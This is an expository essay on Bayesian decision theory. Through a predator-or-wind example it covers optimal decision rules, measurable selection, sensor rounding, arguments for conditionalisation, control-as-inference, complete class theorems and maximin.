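- The readings and the actions each form a complete separable metric space. The real line is one, and so is the space of all lists of n real numbers. Complete means that no limit points are missing, and separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.
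- The permitted pairs of reading and action form a Borel set, and the score is a Borel measurable function of the pair.
- At each reading, the permitted actions form a compact set or a countable union of compact sets, and the score is upper semicontinuous in the action.

Then the readings at which a best action exists form a Borel set. For any ε > 0, there is also a Borel measurable decision function that picks a best action at every reading that has one. At the other readings, the same function picks an action whose score is within ε of the upper limit or, if the scores have no upper limit, an action that scores at least 1/ε.

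With finitely many hidden states, most of this is easy to check. The score is a sum of the values q(s,a) with non-negative weights, so it is upper semicontinuous in the action if each q(s,a) is.

Some such conditions are necessary, since Brown and Purves also give a counterexample with no Borel measurable optimal procedure. Burgess and Maitra (1992), in *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, construct a one-day decision problem in which the player has an optimal action in every state but cannot choose one in a Borel measurable way. Their payoffs and action sets are well behaved. The problem is the state space, which is separable but cannot be complete, because Brown and Purves's theorem would then apply. This problem does not arise for an animal with two actions and a reading on the real line.

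### Exchanging the maximum and the integral

The proof amounts to an exchange of two operations. One side of the equation below searches through whole decision functions, and the other finds the best action at each reading and then integrates:

sup over d of ∫ W(d(x),x) dx = ∫ [sup over a of W(a,x)] dx

Here "sup" is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when there is one. The best-known theorem of this type is in Rockafellar and Wets (1997), *Variational Analysis*. Bùi and Combettes (2023), in *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, bring it and several later versions under one result. For readings and actions that are lists of real numbers, the equation holds under three conditions:

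1. The score is Borel measurable in the reading and action together, and upper semicontinuous in the action. Forbidden actions can have a score of minus infinity, provided that each reading leaves at least one action open.
2. The search on the left covers all measurable decision functions, or at least a class that is rich enough in a sense the theorem makes precise.
3. At least one decision function has a finite total of negative scores, so that the left-hand side does not consist entirely of rules with an infinite loss.

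The first condition holds if the score is continuous in the action at each reading and measurable in the reading for each action. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a notable special case of Rockafellar and Wets's condition. The third condition holds for the animal because its payoffs all lie between −100 and 10. Bùi and Combettes's general version also covers much larger sets of actions, in which a single action could be a whole escape route.

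If the best attainable value is finite, a decision function attains it if and only if it picks a best action at almost every reading, meaning at all readings outside a set of total length zero. An animal that followed the cut point at 1.47 but also fled at a loudness of exactly 0 would still get the best expected value. The finite proof had no such exception because every reading that could occur had a positive probability.

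The second condition is the continuous form of the premise that any action may go with any reading. In the example with two cut points, the condition fails if the animal can only flee above a single level, and the left-hand side is then 4.85 while the right-hand side is 5.21. *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets* (Chancelier, De Lara and Tran, 2021) describes an exact criterion due to Giner. In terms of payoffs, any finite list of decision functions in the class defines a patchwork that follows whichever of them scores highest at each reading. The exchange is valid if and only if, for every such patchwork, the class contains decision functions whose expected value matches the patchwork's or comes arbitrarily close to it.

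The patchwork need not belong to the class. Suppose the animal chooses how far to run, and the distance has to change continuously with loudness. The distance cannot jump from 0 to 50 metres at a cut point, but it can rise from 0 to 50 over a tiny range of loudness, and the loss in expected value shrinks with the range. An animal limited to a single level cannot always approximate a patchwork this way. It can use "always flee" or "flee above 2.09", but their patchwork flees at both extremes, and no single level comes close to the patchwork's value. Chancelier and colleagues acknowledge that Giner's criterion is hard to check, since it involves the class and the integral together.

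*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) states the exchange for randomised choices. The left-hand side allows every joint distribution of reading and action that leaves the distribution of readings unchanged. When the exchange holds, the right-hand side is still the integral of the highest scores, so randomising cannot raise the upper limit on the expected score here either.

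### When no best action exists

An infinite set of actions may have no best member, for instance if the animal can retreat any distance short of a cliff and going further is always safer. Brown and Purves's theorem still gives a measurable rule whose expected value is within ε of the upper limit at each reading.

A shortfall of ε at every point of an infinitely long line adds up to infinity, so a fixed ε does not bound the loss in expected value. We can fix this by making the tolerance depend on how common the reading is. If p(x) = Σ P(s) p(x|s) is the overall density of readings, we allow the score at x to fall short by up to ε × p(x). Since p(x) has a total area of 1, the total shortfall is at most ε. In this case no decision function is optimal, but for every ε > 0 some decision function comes within ε of the ceiling.

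Near-best rules exist even for scores that are not upper semicontinuous. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) uses a result of Bertsekas and Shreve that requires only Borel sets and a Borel measurable score. The near-best rule is then only universally measurable, which is weaker than Borel measurable, but it still has a well-defined expected value under every probability distribution. For any one distribution of readings, a universally measurable rule agrees with a Borel measurable one except on a set of probability zero. An agent with a fixed prior and sensor model can therefore use the Borel version and get the same expected value.

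The curve of highest scores might also not be measurable if it is the upper limit of uncountably many others. Dommel and Pichler don't assume that it is measurable, so, in terms of payoffs, they replace it with the lowest measurable curve that lies on or above the score curve of every decision function in the class, ignoring sets of probability zero. This curve always exists, and it is the upper limit of the score curves of some sequence of decision functions. Using whichever of the first n functions in the sequence scores highest at each reading gives an expected value that rises to the ceiling as n grows, provided that the payoffs are bounded above and the class contains the patchworks.

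### What rounding costs

Real sensors report a limited number of values, so they round. Rounding divides the scale into cells, and the agent has to take the same action throughout each cell. The score of an action in a cell is the integral of W(a,x) over that cell, and the finite rule applies to these scores. The loss from rounding is the sum, over all cells, of

∫ [highest W(a,x) at each x] dx − highest [∫ W(a,x) dx]

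with both integrals taken over the cell. This is never negative. It is zero when one action is best throughout the cell, apart from readings that together have probability zero.

If the animal in the example with means of 0 and 2 has a one-bit sensor that reports only whether x is above or below 1, its best rule is to flee when x is above 1 and stay otherwise. This rule has an expected value of 6.02, compared with 6.32 for the exact reading. The whole loss of 0.30 comes from rustles between 1 and 1.47, which the animal should ignore but flees from because it cannot tell them from louder ones. A one-bit sensor that splits at 1.47 would give the same expected value as the exact reading.

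The result depends on where the divisions lie, and having more of them doesn't guarantee a better one. If the sensor rounds to the nearest whole number, one division falls at 1.5, and the loss is only about 0.001. If it rounds down to a whole number, the nearest divisions are at 1 and 2. The animal's best rule is then to stay whenever the loudness is below 2, which is worth 6.05. Although this sensor distinguishes many levels of loudness, it is worse than a single bit with its split at 1.47.

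But the split at 1.47 suits only one threshold. Suppose a meal becomes twice as valuable, so that being fed is worth 20. Staying is now worth −40 if there is a predator and 20 if there is only wind. Fleeing saves 30 if there is a predator and gives up 20 if there is only wind, so the threshold for the ratio rises to 6 and the cut point to 1.90. The animal would average 15.10 with the exact reading. With the one-bit sensor, it still does best to flee above 1.47, and it averages 14.83. A designer who knows the payoffs and the prior in advance can build a very crude sensor without reducing the average payoff, but the same sensor may do worse when either of them changes.

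Some simplifications of the reading don't reduce expected value, whatever the prior and payoffs. In the example with equal means, the likelihood ratio depends on x only through x², so a sensor could report just how far a rustle was from typical loudness, and not whether it was louder or softer, with no loss. With two hidden states, the same is true of any summary that lets the agent work out the likelihood ratio, because the ratio is the only feature of the reading that affects which score is higher.

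## How is the rule related to Bayes' theorem, and how do they differ?

The score W(a,o) contains the product P(s) P(o|s), which is also the numerator of Bayes' theorem. If we divide the score by P(o), each product becomes a posterior probability:

W(a,o) / P(o) = Σₛ P(s|o) q(s,a)

The right-hand side is the average value of action a under the posterior. P(o) is the same positive number for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest average. For the animal in the long grass, P(loud) is 0.26 and P(soft) is 0.74:

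| Reading | Action | Score | Score divided by P(o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Stay | −1.8 | −6.92 |
| Loud | Flee | −0.8 | −3.08 |
| Soft | Stay | 6.3 | 8.51 |
| Soft | Flee | −0.2 | −0.27 |

The animal can therefore work out the posterior and choose the best action under it, or compare scores without working out the posterior. It chooses the same action either way, and the denominator of Bayes' theorem doesn't affect the choice.

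The denominator does matter when the animal compares a score with a payoff from outside the table. Suppose it could also dive into a burrow, with a guaranteed payoff of −2. Comparing this directly with fleeing's score of −0.8 would wrongly favour fleeing, because the score has not been divided by 0.26, the probability of a loud rustle. Dividing gives fleeing an expected value of −3.08, so the burrow is the better choice. Multiplying the burrow's payoff by 0.26 instead gives it a score of −0.52, which is also better than −0.8.

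Leaving out the denominator saves little computation, because P(o) is a sum over the hidden states and each score already requires a sum of the same length. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes a case in which how often each reading occurs does affect the choice. The agent is penalised for departing from its default tendencies to act. If the defaults are fixed, it can still find the best response to each reading separately. If it can choose the defaults too, the best ones depend on how common every reading is, so it can no longer treat the readings separately.

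### What the theorem leaves out

Bayes' theorem does not specify which action to take. It follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(s and o) equals both P(s|o) P(o) and P(o|s) P(s), and dividing by P(o) gives the theorem. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* relates the share of senior citizens who died, 8.2%, to the share of the dead who were senior citizens, 57%.

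From a prior and a sensor model, the theorem yields a probability for each hidden state. The optimal rule also needs transitions and payoffs, and it yields an action. The most probable state is a poor guide to that action. After a loud rustle the probability of wind is 0.69, and the animal should still flee. If p is the probability of a predator, fleeing saves 35 with probability p and gives up 10 with probability 1 − p, so the animal should flee when

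35p > 10(1 − p), or p > 2/9 ≈ 0.22

After a loud rustle p is 0.31, and after a soft one it is 0.03. Acting on the more probable state would mean fleeing only when p is above 0.5, which would be right if the two mistakes were equally bad.

### One posterior for every payoff table

The posterior doesn't depend on the payoffs, so an agent that knows the posterior can use it for any decision about the same hidden state. The table below shows what the animal should do as the value of a meal changes. The probability 0.31 comes from a loud rustle in the two-reading example. The other two probabilities come from loudness 2 and loudness 4 in the example with normal distributions of equal spread.

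| Payoff of a meal | Flee if P(predator) exceeds | At 0.31 | At 0.45 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | Flee | Flee | Flee |
| 20 | 0.40 | Stay | Flee | Flee |
| 30 | 0.55 | Stay | Stay | Flee |

In the top row the animal flees at all three probabilities. If it has learned only to flee at each of these readings, it will act correctly while a meal is worth 10. But when meals become more valuable, it can't tell which of the three responses to change. An animal that keeps the posterior can adjust at once.

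This holds for any number of hidden states. If two readings lead to the same posterior, every action has the same average value at both, so the agent loses nothing by treating them alike, whatever the payoffs. If the posteriors differ, treating the readings alike loses value under some payoff table. For example, a bet might gain 0.5 in state s and lose 0.5 otherwise. If the probability of s is 0.6 after one reading and 0.4 after another, the agent should accept the bet after the first reading and refuse it after the second. The posterior is therefore the coarsest summary of a reading that lets the agent choose optimally under every payoff table.

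### From conditional probability to new belief

Bayes' theorem relates the conditional probability P(s|o) to other probabilities that hold at the same moment, before the animal hears anything. Under a separate norm, called conditionalisation, an animal that has heard a loud rustle should believe with probability 0.31 that a predator is there. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, calls the theorem "Bayes's Theorem" and the norm "Bayes's Rule". In Metcalf's example with playing cards, a hypothesis has a probability of 7.7%, and of 9.5% on the supposition that some evidence is true. Someone who learns the evidence should move to 9.5%, which then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

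An animal that jumped to a probability of 0.60 after a loud rustle would break no law of probability. Its old and new beliefs would each satisfy Bayes' theorem. But it would violate a norm about how the two sets of beliefs should be connected, and that norm needs a separate argument.

The optimal rule doesn't depend on the norm that agents should update their beliefs by conditionalisation. An animal could fix its whole decision function using the prior and the sensor model, and then follow it without changing any belief. But an agent that chooses by consulting its current beliefs does need to update them, and the optimal rule provides an argument for doing so by conditionalisation.

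### The argument from expected value

The argument goes back to Savage (1954), I. J. Good (1967) and Peter Brown (1976). Good's paper concerned a neighbouring question, whether to look at free evidence at all. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Good proved that a coherent agent in Savage's theory always prefers to collect such evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper. Brown's argument takes the evidence as given and compares ways of responding to it. Call a complete set of responses, with new beliefs for each possible piece of evidence, an updating plan. The premises are these:

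1. The agent's present degrees of belief are probabilities.
2. The agent will learn exactly one proposition from a known list, and will be certain of it. The propositions exclude one another and together cover every case, as "loud" and "soft" do.
3. The agent already has a degree of belief in each proposition on the list.
4. The updating plan gives one set of new beliefs for each proposition.
5. After updating, the agent will face a decision and will choose an action with the highest expected value under its new beliefs.
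6. An updating plan is worth whatever the resulting actions are worth, and the agent should adopt a plan with the highest expected value as judged by its present beliefs.

The proof again relies on P(o) cancelling. At a given reading, an agent that conditionalises takes an action with the highest average value under P(s|o). Multiplying by P(o) turns the averages back into the scores W(a,o), so this action also has the highest score. No other plan leads to a higher-scoring action at that reading. Summing over the readings shows that no plan has a higher expected value than conditionalising. Pettigrew (2012) sets out these steps in the lecture notes *Bayesian epistemology III*.

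Other plans sometimes do as well as conditionalising. An animal that moves its probability to 0.15 after a loud rustle is below 2/9, so it stays and averages 4.5 instead of 5.5. But one that moves to 0.60 flees, which is the right action, so it loses nothing. Its mistake lowers its expected value only under other payoffs. If a meal is worth 20, for example, it still flees when it should stay, and its expected value is 1.2 below the best possible. The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* states that conditionalising is strictly better whenever it leads to a uniquely best action. As the animal that moves to 0.60 shows, this is true only if the rival plan leads to a different action.

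In general, any plan that departs from conditionalisation at a reading with positive probability does worse in some decision problem and better in none. This is a weak reason to conditionalise for an animal that faces one choice all its life, since any belief on the right side of 2/9 would lead it to the best action. It is a stronger reason for an agent that doesn't know which decisions it will use its beliefs to make.

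Another argument for conditionalising uses bets. Suppose an agent considers bets fair when they are priced at its own probabilities, and plans to move to 0.60 after a loud rustle. Before the rustle, it sells for 0.31 a bet that pays 1 if there is a predator, with the sale void if the rustle is soft. It also pays 0.052 for a bet that pays 0.2 if the rustle is loud. If the rustle is soft, it loses the 0.052. If the rustle is loud, it buys back the predator bet for 0.60 and loses about 0.14 overall, whether or not there is a predator. An agent that conditionalises can't suffer such a guaranteed loss.

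In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) objects to an argument of this type for a related principle. The bets come one after another, he argues, and an agent that foresees the later bet will refuse the earlier one. The same objection could be made here. The argument from expected value avoids the problem because it involves only one decision, made after the evidence has arrived.

### What the argument assumes

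In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) examines the premise that a plan gives one set of new beliefs for each piece of evidence. Suppose a meteorologist thinks a hurricane has hit Panama City (60% probability), Pensacola (20%), Mobile (15%) or Biloxi (5%). A friend then tells her that it hit Florida, where the first two towns are. Conditionalising gives 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. A different plan might let her adopt either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and give her a similar choice if she learns that the hurricane did not hit Florida. This plan never permits the beliefs that conditionalising requires, and the question is whether it is a worse plan.

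The answer depends on how we value a plan with several permitted responses. If we average the payoffs of those responses, conditionalising does at least as well as her plan in every decision and better in some. But we could also describe the possible worlds more finely, so that each one specifies which beliefs she adopts, and assign probabilities on which her adopting 80% is evidence that the hurricane hit Panama City. Her plan then amounts to conditionalising on both the friend's answer and her response to it, and the argument gives no reason to reject it. Pettigrew finds averaging reasonable but knows of no argument that rules out the finer description. The betting argument is weaker, because it gives no reason to reject her plan on either approach.

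The animal's problem assumes that only the reading carries information about the hidden state. If the animal picked between two posteriors at random, its pick would therefore be unrelated to whether predators are present, and averaging them would be correct. If its moods varied with the presence of predators, they would be a second sense reading and would belong in the sensor model.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, considers cases where the propositions an agent might learn can be true together. For example, someone about to turn on a radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore. It may also be raining there when the radio doesn't mention it or produces only static, so "it is raining in Singapore" and "nothing new" can both be true. Schoenfield proves that in such cases the plan that maximises the expected accuracy of the resulting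 beliefs is to conditionalise on having learned the proposition. This agrees with conditionalising on the proposition itself only if the agent is certain that it will learn the proposition exactly when it is true.

The difference can change the best action. Suppose the animal notices every loud rustle from a predator but only half of those from the wind, because windy days are noisy. The probability of a predator is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31, given that a loud rustle occurred, but 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47, given that the animal heard one. If a meal is worth 20, the break-even probability is 0.40, so the first figure favours staying and the second favours fleeing. Fleeing is right because the animal acts on hearing the rustle. The optimal rule handles this correctly as long as o stands for what the sensor reports, because exactly one report occurs each time and P(o|s) already allows for the sensor's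 misses and errors.

A change of belief can also fail to be learning. Maher imagines a drug that will make you certain how a coin will land, though you have no reason to think the certainty will be correct. You can bet on the toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. Before taking the drug, you would decline. Afterwards, you would bet with full confidence and, by your present probabilities, lose 50 cents on average. Maher suggests that you regard a possible change as learning only if your present probabilities, given that you will come to hold certain new ones, equal those new ones. On Maher's view, conditionalisation is therefore rationally required only under suitable conditions.

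Even if all its premises hold, the argument only supports a plan for what to believe. Pettigrew points out that we need further assumptions to show that an agent should hold the planned beliefs once the evidence arrives. One such set of assumptions is that the agent always knows in advance what it might learn, has to plan for it, and has to keep to the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions.

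### The same argument for accuracy

Some philosophers want a reason to conditionalise that doesn't depend on practical payoffs such as money or food. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalising is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, which measures how good beliefs are as beliefs, usually by their accuracy. The proof follows Brown's, except that the action is adopting a set of beliefs and the payoff is their accuracy.

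One common measure penalises a degree of belief r by (1 − r)² if the proposition is true and by r² if it is false. After a loud rustle, the expected penalty for believing in a predator to degree r is

0.31 (1 − r)² + 0.69 r²

which is lowest when r is 0.31. At that point it is about 0.21, compared with 0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0.56 at r = 0.9. This is the optimal rule again, applied to an agent whose action is to state a probability. Unlike an animal with two actions, this agent pays for every error, however small, and so conditionalising is the unique best plan.

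The result depends on the measure. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the expected penalty would be 0.31(1 − r) + 0.69r, which is lowest at r = 0, so the agent would do best to be certain that the wind was responsible. The argument excludes such measures by requiring strict propriety, which means that when expected accuracy is calculated using any set of probabilities, that set scores higher than every other. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* defends this requirement by noting that any set of probabilities could be the only rational one to hold, for example if the agent learned that they were the objective chances. If a measure then favoured abandoning them, following it would be a mistake.

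*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) revisits an accuracy argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew. It takes as a premise that an agent should maximise "evidentially-truncated" expected utility, which keeps the prior's weights but counts only the worlds that fit the evidence. For the animal, that quantity is the score W(a,o). An agent that accepts this premise therefore accepts the optimal rule, and applying that rule to beliefs gives conditionalisation.

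### Choosing an action as a problem of inference

The relation can also run the other way, so that an ordinary calculation of a posterior yields the best action. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, show how, so that software written for inference can solve decision problems. They treat the action as a random variable and give every action the same prior probability at each reading. They then replace the payoff with an event, here called success, whose probability is the state-action value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

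P(success|s,a) = (q(s,a) − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q)

The animal's values run from −45 to 10, so the calculation adds 45 to each and divides by 55:

| Hidden state | Stay | Flee |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0 | 0.64 |
| Wind | 1 | 0.82 |

The event is fictitious. It is a device for turning an average value into a probability. Averaged over the posterior for a loud rustle, the probability of success is 0.69 for staying and 0.76 for fleeing. Now suppose that the rustle was loud and that success occurred, and ask which action the animal took. Both actions had a prior probability of ½, so Bayes' theorem gives

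P(flee|loud, success) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.69) ≈ 0.52

Fleeing is both the more probable action and the best one. The most probable action is always the best one here, because adding a constant to every value, dividing by a positive number and multiplying by equal priors all leave the order of the averages unchanged. For a soft rustle, the same calculation gives staying a probability of 0.54.

The agent has to take the most probable action. If it instead drew an action at random with these probabilities, it would flee from 52% of loud rustles and stay for 54% of soft ones. Its expected value would be about 2.06, compared with 5.5 for the optimal rule, 4.5 for always staying and 1.75 for tossing a fair coin at every rustle. The 0.52 for loud rustles is the probability that an animal choosing at random had fled, given that it succeeded, and this is no reason to flee with that frequency. The number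 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the payoffs were rescaled from −100 instead of −45, it would be 0.51, although the problem and the best action would be the same.

The construction also requires equal priors. If the animal habitually stayed, with a prior probability of 0.9, the probability of fleeing given success would fall to 0.11, and the most probable action would be the wrong one. The construction also assumes that the action depends only on the reading, so the action gives no further information about the hidden state. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on cases where the action does give further information.

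When the best action is chosen at each reading, the overall probability of success is 0.918. Multiplying by 55 and subtracting 45 converts this back to the expected value of 5.5. Shachter and Peot also show that the fictitious event isn't needed. A modified algorithm multiplies the prior, the sensor model and the unscaled values, then sums over the hidden states to produce the table of scores directly.

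Control-as-inference methods in machine learning also condition on success but usually define its probability differently. In the version that Gottwald and Braun describe, the probability of success is e^r, where r is a reward that is never positive. Subtracting 10 from each of the animal's payoffs meets that requirement. Being fed then counts as success with probability 1, being safe but unfed with probability e^(−10), or about 0.00005, and being eaten with a probability of practically zero. After a loud rustle, staying succeeds with probability 0.85 and fleeing almost never does, so the method selects staying, because the exponential makes being unfed nearly as bad as being eaten. Dividing all the payoffs by 1,000 beforehand would make fleeing the more probable action again, because e^r is almost a straight line over such a short range. Conditioning on success therefore maximises expected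 payoff only if the probability of success rises linearly with the payoff.

The more direct approach of conditioning on the outcome that the agent wants fails for the animal, because only staying can lead to a meal. Given "fed", the probability that the animal stayed is therefore 1, however loud the rustle. Gottwald and Braun object more generally that this approach means choosing a goal for how desirable it is, regardless of how achievable it is.

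They find a different problem in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents an agent's preferences as a desired probability distribution over outcomes. In an early version, the agent rates actions by how closely the predicted distribution matches the desired one. If the desired distribution gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "unfed" 0.1, the agent rates an action that brings a meal nine times out of ten above one that brings a meal every time. An agent that maximises expected payoff would choose the action that always brings a meal.

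## Why use these probabilities, and why maximise the average?

The derivation assumes a prior, a sensor model, a set of payoffs and the aim of maximising the average payoff. An agent that doubts any of these has no reason yet to follow the rule. The prior is the most disputed of the four, and Wald's statement of the problem left it out, so we next consider how much the animal can decide without a prior.

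### Ruling out decision functions without a prior

Without a prior, each of the animal's four decision functions has two values, one for each hidden state:

| Decision function | Value if predator | Value if wind |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | −45 | 10 |
| Flee when loud | −17 | 8 |
| Always flee | −10 | 0 |
| Flee when soft | −38 | 2 |

For example, if there is a predator, an animal that flees when the rustle is loud will flee with probability 0.8 and stay with probability 0.2, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−45) = −17.

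One decision function dominates another if it is at least as good in every hidden state and better in at least one. A decision function is admissible if no other dominates it. "Flee when loud" dominates "flee when soft", since −17 is better than −38 and 8 is better than 2. The animal can therefore reject "flee when soft" without knowing how common predators are. The other three are admissible.

An admissible rule doesn't necessarily dominate every inadmissible one. For example, "always flee" doesn't dominate "flee when soft", because always fleeing does worse in the wind. As Rougier points out, someone using an inadmissible rule has no reason to switch to an admissible one just because it is admissible.

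Suppose predators cause a share p of all rustles. The expected values are 10 − 55p for "always stay", 8 − 25p for "flee when loud", −10p for "always flee" and 2 − 40p for "flee when soft". "Always stay" is best when p is below 1/15 (about 0.067), "flee when loud" is best between 1/15 and 8/15 (about 0.533), and "always flee" is best above 8/15. "Flee when soft" is never best. The three admissible tables are therefore exactly the ones that maximise expected value for some prior p.

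This is an instance of the complete class theorem. Wald (1947) gave an early version in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*: for any decision procedure, some procedure that is best under a prior does at least as well in every state. In Rougier's version, which covers finitely many hidden states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is best under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

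One direction has a short proof. If a rule is best under such a prior, no other rule can dominate it, because a dominating rule would have a higher average under the same prior.

The other direction uses a picture. Plot each decision function as a point, with its value under a predator on the horizontal axis and its value under wind on the vertical axis. An animal that chooses between two tables at random gets a point on the line between them, so the attainable points fill a parallelogram with the four tables at its corners. Take any admissible point. The points that would dominate it lie above it, to its right, or both, and none of them is attainable. This quarter-plane and the parallelogram are both convex, which means that each contains the whole line between any two of its points. A straight line always separates two convex regions that do not overlap. Here the line passes through the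 admissible point, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quarter-plane. Its equation is therefore

w₁ × (value if predator) + w₂ × (value if wind) = c

where neither weight is negative. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and they form a prior. The left-hand side is then the expected value under that prior, and no attainable point has more than c.

With p = 0.1, the line touches the parallelogram only at "flee when loud", where c is 5.5. The line gets steeper as p rises. At p = 8/15 it runs along the edge from "flee when loud" to "always flee", so these two rules and all mixtures of them are equally good. With more than two hidden states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

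The proof needs the mixtures. The blog post *Complete Class* gives an example with three options, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. No prior makes the first option best, yet neither of the other two dominates it. But tossing a fair coin to choose between those two is worth 5.5 on average in each world, which dominates the first option and makes it inadmissible.

### How far the theorem extends

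The separating line can be horizontal or vertical, which makes one of the weights zero. With finitely many states, readings and actions, we can always tilt the line slightly to make both weights positive. With infinitely many actions this can fail, as a reader's comment on *Complete Class* shows. Suppose a forecaster states a probability that a coin will land heads, and receives the squared penalty from the accuracy argument. Stating 0 is admissible, because every other forecast is penalised if the coin lands tails. But it has the lowest expected penalty only if heads has probability zero.

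The same problem arises when there are infinitely many possible readings. Suppose the animal hears loudness on a continuous scale, with the same spread for wind and for predators. Never fleeing is then admissible, because any other habit makes the animal miss some meals when there is only wind. But if predators have any positive probability, the animal should flee when a rustle is loud enough.

With infinitely many hidden states, rules that are best under a prior may not be enough. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts how Wald widened the class. A rule belongs to the wider class if, along some sequence of priors, its shortfall from the best possible average shrinks to zero. The usual example is using the average of the measurements to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, with squared error as the loss. The University of Washington notes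 *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* show that, with a normal prior, the best estimate lies between this average and the prior's mean. As the prior spreads out, the expected loss of the best estimate approaches that of the plain average.

The modern statement in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) is that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either best under some prior or a limit of rules that are. The converse is false. When three or more normal means are estimated at once, the plain averages are a limit of rules that are each best under some prior, but Charles Stein showed that another estimator dominates them.

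### Efficient choices and the weights behind them

The complete class theorem assumes the sensor model. An argument by John Wentworth, in a blog post, assumes only that choices don't waste anything. In Wentworth's setup, a world specifies everything, including what the agent observes, so the animal has four worlds: predator and loud, predator and soft, wind and loud, and wind and soft. *Complete Class* treats a faulty thermometer the same way, counting the error as part of the world.

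Suppose the animal's choices are Pareto-efficient, which means that it could not do better in one world without doing worse in another. By the separating-line argument, there are weights for the worlds such that its choices maximise the weighted sum of the payoffs. Its action at a loud rustle affects only the two worlds in which the rustle is loud, so this action must maximise

w(predator, loud) q(predator, a) + w(wind, loud) q(wind, a)

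This is the score W(a,o), with weights in place of P(s) P(o|s). Dividing it by the total weight of the two worlds gives an average under conditional probabilities. The animal therefore acts as if it had conditionalised on the sound, even if it has never calculated a probability. The same holds for each of several decisions that depend on different information. For teams, however, it matters that actions that are best one at a time may not be the best combination.

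The argument derives the form of the rule but hardly restricts the weights. With four worlds, "flee when soft" is Pareto-efficient because it does better than "flee when loud" when a predator is quiet or the wind is loud. It maximises the weighted sum if the weights correspond to predators usually being quiet. All four tables are efficient, so efficiency alone rules out none of them. The sensor model ruled out "flee when soft" earlier.

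The weights also don't have to match how often things happen. An animal that always flees acts as if predators caused more than 8/15 of rustles. If predators cause only a tenth, it averages −1.0 when it could average 5.5, but its behaviour is still efficient. The weights don't have to be the animal's beliefs either. A commenter on *Complete Class* draws a comparison with Nash bargaining, in which two parties reach an efficient agreement by maximising the product of their gains. The agreement also maximises some weighted sum of their interests, but those weights are worked out afterwards and played no part in reaching it. The post's author largely agrees with this criticism.

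Wentworth suggests that we can learn more from many decisions than from one. Suitable payoffs can explain almost any single table. For example, "flee when soft" would be sensible for an animal that gained by running from the wind and lost by running from predators. Wentworth expects that, with enough decisions based on different information, some patterns of behaviour will fit no payoffs, but admits to having no example.

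Suppose that on some days the animal can only smell, and that a scent is strong with probability 0.8 if there is a predator and 0.2 if there is only wind. The animal flees from loud rustles but not soft ones, and from faint scents but not strong ones. If the payoffs depend only on the action and on whether a predator is there, the first habit is strictly best only if fleeing is better with a predator and staying is better with wind. The second habit requires the reverse, so no payoff table makes both strictly best. Consistent behaviour across many kinds of information is therefore some evidence that one set of payoffs explains it, but it doesn't show that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

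### What the payoffs mean

We also need to justify the payoffs by saying what it means for being eaten to be worth −100, a meal 10, and being safe but unfed 0. The standard way to do this uses a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *Complete Class* also uses to get numerical payoffs within each world. On this account, the numbers mean that the animal would be indifferent between being safe but unfed for certain and a gamble with a 1/11 chance of being eaten and a 10/11 chance of a meal.

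The theorem requires the agent's preferences between gambles to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that combining two gambles with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If these conditions hold, payoffs can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff. The −100 then already includes the agent's caution about disasters, so there is no need to add more by maximising something other than the average.

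The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classes theorems of this kind as one type of argument for maximising expected utility. The other type appeals to the long run. If 1,000 animals each hear one rustle and flee when it is loud, their payoffs will total about 5,500, with a standard deviation of about 470. If they all stay, the total will be about 4,500, with a standard deviation of about 760.

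This is a good argument for a population, or for an agent that makes many small independent choices, but a weak one for a single animal, because if a predator kills it, it has no later choices to offset the loss. A companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), includes risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility.

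### Maximin and minimax regret

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that an agent should not choose a dominated action. The hard part is choosing among the rest. The maximin criterion selects the decision function whose worst value across the hidden states is highest. For the animal, the worst values are −45 for always staying, −38 for fleeing when soft, −17 for fleeing when loud and −10 for always fleeing, so under this criterion it should always flee.

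Wald thought such a solution was generally reasonable when there is no prior or the experimenter doesn't know it. An animal that always flees averages at least −10 however common predators become, while one that flees only when the rustle is loud could average as low as −17. A guaranteed minimum average is especially useful against an opponent, such as predators that learn the animal's habits and come more often when it relaxes.

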